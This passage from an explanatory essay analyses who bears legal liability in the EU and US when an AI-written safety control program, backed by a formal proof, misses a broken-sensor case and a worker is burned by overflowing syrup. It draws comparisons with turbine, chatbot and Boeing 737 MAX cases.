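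A further presumption helps claimants who face excessive difficulties because of technical complexity, provided they show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The worker hardly needs it against the integrator, since an expert could explain the fill-valve program in a few minutes. It might matter more in a claim against the maker of the AI model, which would require explaining why a very large neural network omitted a safeguard. But the worker would still have to show that a defect in the model was likely, and a simpler explanation for the missing safeguard is that nobody mentioned the wire.

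The integrator may rebut any of these presumptions, and a proof can help. If the worker alleged that the program had opened the valve while the high-level signal was on, the proof would be good evidence that it did not. The proof would not rebut the allegation that the signal was off when the tank was full.

### What the worker can recover and the operator cannot

The worker can claim for the burns, for medically recognised psychological harm and for lost earnings. Whether the worker can also claim for pain and suffering depends on national law. The integrator cannot limit this liability by contract. Poor maintenance by the operator would not reduce it, but the worker's own fault could.

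The operator cannot claim under the directive for the €80,000 of syrup, because only natural persons can claim and the directive excludes property that its owner uses exclusively for professional purposes. If the syrup ruined the worker's own phone, the worker could claim for the phone, but the operator would have to rely on its contract for the syrup.

The claim also generally expires ten years after the product entered the market, or 25 years if the injury takes a long time to appear. This matters for safety functions because they may go unused for years. If a plant needs a certain trip once every ten years on average, at random times, there is about a 37% chance (e⁻¹) that it will not need the trip in the first ten years. In that case, a fault that disables the trip would injure nobody until after the claim had expired.

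### National laws and the withdrawn AI directive

Member states had to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. By Reed Smith's count, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer. Twelve other states had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its new act, which was promulgated on 27 October. Januschewsky reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

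The delays matter because an injured person generally cannot directly enforce a directive against a private company until a country has adopted it into national law. If the syrup plant were in a country that still had not done so in 2027, the worker might have to start with the old law and argue over whether software counts as a product.

National laws will also differ in places. Reed Smith found that the proposals in Finland and Sweden describe the "excessive difficulties" in softer terms, which may make it easier for claimants to rely on that presumption. It is unclear whether the directive permits this.

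The European Commission planned a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

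The AI Act does not fill this gap, because it regulates how companies build and use AI and gives an injured worker no claim for damages. But the withdrawn directive would probably have changed little in the worker's claim against the integrator, which the worker can already win without proving fault. It could have mattered more in a claim against the AI company.

### Negligence and workers' compensation

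The engineer and the assessor could still be liable for negligence if they failed to take reasonable care and this caused the injury. Courts usually compare a professional with a competent member of the same profession. That comparison looks bad for the engineer, because a safety requirements specification under IEC 61511 has to cover sensor failure. A competent engineer would therefore be expected to ask what happens when the wire breaks, even without a verifier.

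If the engineer is an employee, the integrator normally has to pay for the mistake. A self-employed consultant would be personally exposed to claims and would depend on professional insurance. The assessor approved a specification with an obvious gap, but the assessor's liability is less certain because national laws differ on whether someone who inspects a design for a company also owes a duty to the people who later work beside the finished system.

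The operator may have been careless too, for instance by never testing the float switch. But in many countries, including Germany and the United States, workers' compensation covers an injured worker's medical costs and part of the lost wages without proof of fault, and in return the worker usually cannot sue the employer for negligence. The worker can still sue other companies, and has reason to, because compensation schemes often pay nothing for pain and suffering.

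This arrangement shifts lawsuits from the operator to the integrator. Under the EU directive, anyone who has taken over the worker's rights by law or contract can also bring the claim, so a compensation fund that has paid the medical bills may be able to recover the cost from the integrator. Whether the integrator can then make a careless operator contribute depends on national law.

### Contracts decide who pays for the syrup

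The contract between operator and integrator governs most of the business losses, so liability for them depends heavily on how it describes the work. If the integrator promised "protection against overflow", it broke the contract. If it promised a program that satisfies an attached list of properties, the proof shows that it delivered one. An operator who accepts a list of properties as the definition of the work also accepts the risk that the list is incomplete.

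A US case illustrates how little the buyer may recover even when the program is plainly wrong. Wiener (2020), in *Golden Spread Electric Cooperative v. Emerson Process Management Power & Water Solutions*, wrote the decision for a federal appeals court. Emerson had installed a new control system on a steam turbine in Texas. The power failed during commissioning in March 2015, and as the turbine coasted to a stop, the software switched off an oil pump while no other source of oil was available. The turbine overheated. The property that the program violated is easy to write:

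```
AG( (TurbineSpinning ∧ ¬OtherOilSupply) → ¬StopPump )
```

The owner, Golden Spread, sued for more than $8 million. Emerson had already corrected the software, and the trial court held that the contract required nothing more. The appeals court rejected the negligence and product liability claims. Under Texas's economic loss rule, a buyer whose product damages only itself must rely on the contract, and the court treated the turbine and its new controls as one product. Wiener called it a close issue, but noted that both companies were experienced and had negotiated over liability. The owner's insurer, which had helped cover a payout of nearly $8 million, could not recover anything either.

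A court might treat syrup differently from a turbine. Wiener cites an earlier case in which a reactor heater exploded and the owner could recover for damage to other property nearby. In another case he cites, plastic bags split and spoiled the corn dough inside, but the dough maker could not recover for the dough because the court saw dough and bag as a single finished product. A Texas court could compare the syrup with either the property near the reactor or the dough.

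Contracts often waive claims for lost production as well. In July 2026 the same appeals court enforced such a waiver against a power company in *Alta v. General Electric* (Engelhardt, 2026). The waiver also protected the seller's subcontractors, so General Electric could rely on it even though it had not signed the contract, had become a subcontractor only after the alleged wrongdoing, and was accused of fraud. The court described a subcontractor as someone who contracts with the contractor instead of the customer. An AI company whose service the integrator subscribes to might argue that it fits this description, but a court could well decide that selling a general tool is not subcontracting.

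The integrator will find it hard to pass on its own losses. AI terms such as Siemens's leave the checking to the customer and may exclude any warranty. Some control vendors go further and restrict how customers may use a product. Emerson's *Product-Specific Terms* (2026), for example, forbid customers from using one of its programs to control plant processes. The EU directive's ban on limiting liability by contract does not help the integrator, because it protects only the injured person.

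With a contract that excludes lost production, and ignoring insurance and workers' compensation, the losses from the accident would probably fall like this:

| Loss | Amount | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's injury | €500,000 | Integrator |
| Syrup | €80,000 | Integrator if it promised overflow protection, operator if it promised only the listed properties |
| Lost production | €300,000 | Operator |

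The AI company pays nothing in any row, even though its model wrote the program. That is fairly easy to defend in this accident, because the request didn't include the missing safeguard. It would be harder to defend if the request had stated that a broken wire must close the valve, the model had left this out of the program, and the engineer had forgotten to write the property. The integrator would still be liable to the worker because it sold the station, and the AI company's terms would probably still block most of the integrator's claim against the company.

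### US law on software as a product

Each U.S. state has its own product liability law, and courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product. Reed Smith's *Courts redefining software as product generates new risks* gives the usual reasons: software is intangible, companies often license it instead of selling it, and its faults resemble bad service. Lubin (2025), in *On Software Bugs and Legal Bugs*, surveyed all fifty states and found widespread inconsistency, including over software embedded in other products.

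A worker burned by a filling station in Ohio or Texas could avoid much of this dispute by suing over the whole station, since a tank with a valve and a controller is clearly a product. Whether software counts as a product matters more for a supplier that sold only the program, and for the AI company.

Recent cases against AI companies concern chatbots. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss a claim by a mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after allegedly becoming obsessed with chatbots on the Character.AI app, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The court treated the app as a product only for defects in its design, not for ideas or expressions within it, according to Mondaq's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*

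AI companies still dispute that product liability law applies to their chatbots. In the consolidated California lawsuits against it, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", the National Law Review reports. In May 2026, Google argued that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

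The Florida ruling is of limited use to the worker because a control program written by a chatbot is one of the chatbot's outputs. A lawyer would have to argue that the defect lies in the chatbot's design, perhaps because it writes overflow protection without asking how the sensor behaves when its wire breaks. No ruling described here has tested that argument.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle nationally that AI systems are products. According to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, people could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise or an unreasonably dangerous product. The bill would also restrict unfair liability waivers. It has gained co-sponsors, including two in March 2026, but PolicyRisk still lists it as introduced rather than enacted.

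Even if the bill passed, it would apply to the language model, not to the fixed ST program in the controller. The worker would still have to prove that a defect in the model led to the burn.

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, defines a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer intended. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, describes a difficulty in applying this definition to AI. In Geistfeld's example, an airbag is designed to open under certain physical conditions, and if it follows that specification but the passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned. AI safety measures usually have a broader aim, such as "do not crash", so every crash counts as a malfunction, however carefully the developer worked. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" and would instead ask whether the product was more dangerous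 than properly warned consumers expect.

Like the airbag, the fill-valve program did what it was designed to do, which was to close the valve when one of two signals was on. An American worker would therefore do better to argue that the design was defective because a safer one was available. The integrator could have reversed the wiring and added another switch at little cost.

Geistfeld does not discuss control programs, but his reasoning would give integrators an incentive to write narrow specifications. If the integrator had written the more useful property, "the tank never overflows", any overflow would depart from its stated intention and might count as a malfunction. A narrow property about the signal would reduce the integrator's legal risk but give the worker beside the tank less protection. Geistfeld's preferred standard would remove much of this incentive, because it depends on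 what users expect and not on how the manufacturer phrased its goal.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX airliners show how liability was assigned when software followed a faulty requirement. A system on the aircraft called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In October 2018 off Indonesia and in March 2019 in Ethiopia, the sensor's readings were wrong, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

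The software "kept functioning as designed", according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Like the fill-valve program, it relied on a single signal and could not detect that the signal was false.

The design did violate higher-level requirements. Investigators for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing's own rules prohibited MCAS from interfering with recovery from a dive, but it interfered in both crashes. Likewise, the fill-valve program satisfied its narrow property about the signal while the tank overflowed.

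Boeing set the requirements for the software, and Rockwell Collins wrote it to Boeing's specification. In November 2021, Boeing accepted sole liability to the families of the Ethiopian victims for compensatory damages. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois approved the agreement in its *Agreed Order on Joint Motion to Approve Stipulation* (2021), which also dismissed all the participating families' claims against Rockwell Collins and the maker of the sensor.

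This is weaker precedent than it looks, because the parties agreed on the outcome and no judge or jury decided whether Rockwell Collins should have questioned the design. Boeing also had its own reasons to settle. In return, the families gave up punitive damages and further searches for evidence of wrongdoing, according to *Boeing accepts sole responsibility for 737 MAX crashes*, a Seattle Times report reprinted by AviationPros. The order applies only to those lawsuits.

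Still, the EU directive's defence for component makers would probably have produced the same outcome. The outcome also suggests that approval by an outside body offers limited protection. US regulators had certified the 737 MAX, and the House report, quoted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), called it a "compliant airplane" that crashed twice in under five months. Boeing had not told key officials about changes to the software, according to Fortune (2025). An integrator that hid the wiring from its assessor could expect even less protection from the assessor's approval.

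The comparison with AI is imperfect because Rockwell Collins's engineers knew they were writing software for an aircraft and could have objected to the single sensor, while an AI company usually doesn't know that a particular filling station exists. But its model might have enough information to flag a design flaw, and customers may come to expect that it will. If most models routinely prompted users to consider what happens when a wire breaks, a court could decide that a model that never did so lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Under the EU directive, the existence of a better product would not be enough to show this.

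### Who should bear the loss

The argument for holding the integrator liable is that it can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. It chose the switch, saw the wiring and decided which properties to check. It can also include the cost of a second switch in its price, whereas the AI company cannot inspect every tank. But many integrators are small. A firm with ten employees may not survive a €500,000 claim, and if it goes bankrupt, the victims go uncompensated. The EU directive gives small software suppliers some protection by letting them agree with a manufacturer that it will not seek repayment from them. An integrator that sells whole stations does not benefit, because under that rule it is the manufacturer.

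Supporters of AI developer liability compare AI with ordinary goods. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley asks why AI should be different from a defective toy car, and the Green politician Kim van Sparrentak makes the same point about an exploding phone charger. A better argument for control code is that one model may write programs for thousands of plants, so a mistake such as calling a timer before setting its inputs will recur in many of them, and only the developer can correct it in the model.

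But the toy car and the charger injure people directly, while an AI-written program passes through an integrator that can test it, change it or reject it. If developers had to pay for every accident, they might simply ban the use of their models for safety work. Engineers would lose a useful tool or, more likely, use it without telling anyone. Developer liability makes more sense for errors a developer could have found by testing its model, such as ignoring a stated priority, than for a broken wire that nobody mentioned.

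Insurance would pay the worker fastest, and workers' compensation already shows that such a scheme can work without a trial over fault. An insurer could also charge less to integrators that analyse sensor faults, which would reward the right precaution. Premiums are hard to set, however, because insurers need records of past losses and accident reports rarely show whether AI wrote the program. An insurer that expects to recover its payments may also fail to do so, as happened in the turbine case. The EU directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims when the liable company is insolvent or nobody is liable, preferably without public money.

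Sharing the loss is attractive because each party could have prevented the accident. The integrator could have analysed the wiring, the operator could have tested the switch, the assessor could have noticed the gap, and the model could have returned a clarifying question. The directive already allows the worker to claim the full amount from any liable company, which can then seek contributions from the others. But how the companies share the loss depends on their contracts, and under today's terms of service the integrator could easily bear all of it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) presents responsibility along the chain from AI developer to user as one of the open problems in the European debate.

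In the syrup accident, it seems right for the integrator to pay the worker first, because this gives the worker one clear party to sue, and that party had the best chance to prevent the injury. It would be fairer if the integrator could then recover from the AI company when records show that the model did not follow a clear instruction, whatever the terms of service say. Compulsory insurance for integrators of safety functions would protect the worker if the integrator went bankrupt.

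### Does the proof help the defendant or the claimant?

In a product liability claim, the integrator's care is mostly irrelevant, so the proof helps only by ruling out certain causes. It helps more in a negligence claim, because standards often don't require a formal proof for a function like this one, and an engineer who provided one anyway took more care than many colleagues would have.

The same file also records everything the engineer thought of, so anyone can see that none of the listed properties covers a broken wire. If the list includes the assumption "when the tank is full, the high-level signal is on", the worker's lawyer will ask who checked it. A signed record of tests on the switch and its wiring would be a good answer. Without one, the written assumption shows that the engineer knew the proof depended on the sensor and did nothing about it.

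The claimant can use the verifier too. If the model includes the tank and `HighLevel` is fixed at off, the verifier would return the accident as a counterexample. That would undermine any claim that nobody could have discovered the defect. It might also persuade an American jury, because jurors tend to judge designs with hindsight once a case depends on whether the harm was preventable (Chambers, *Product Liability and Safety*, 2026).

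The most damaging record would be a counterexample that the integrator had seen and dismissed. If an early run had shown the tank overflowing with the signal off, and the engineer had marked it "spurious, sensor assumed to work", the file would prove that the integrator knew of the danger. Boeing had a similar record. In 2012, a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not share this finding with the regulator, and the House committee later published it.

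The missing safeguard is visible in the wiring diagram whether or not a proof exists, so writing down as little as possible, as a cautious lawyer might advise, would not hide it. Without a list of properties, the integrator would also find it harder to show that it had considered any hazards, and it would lose the evidence that rules out other causes. It would be better protected by listing each assumption about the plant beside the proof, with the date and the name of the person who checked it. That record would probably have exposed the wiring problem before anyone filled the tank.
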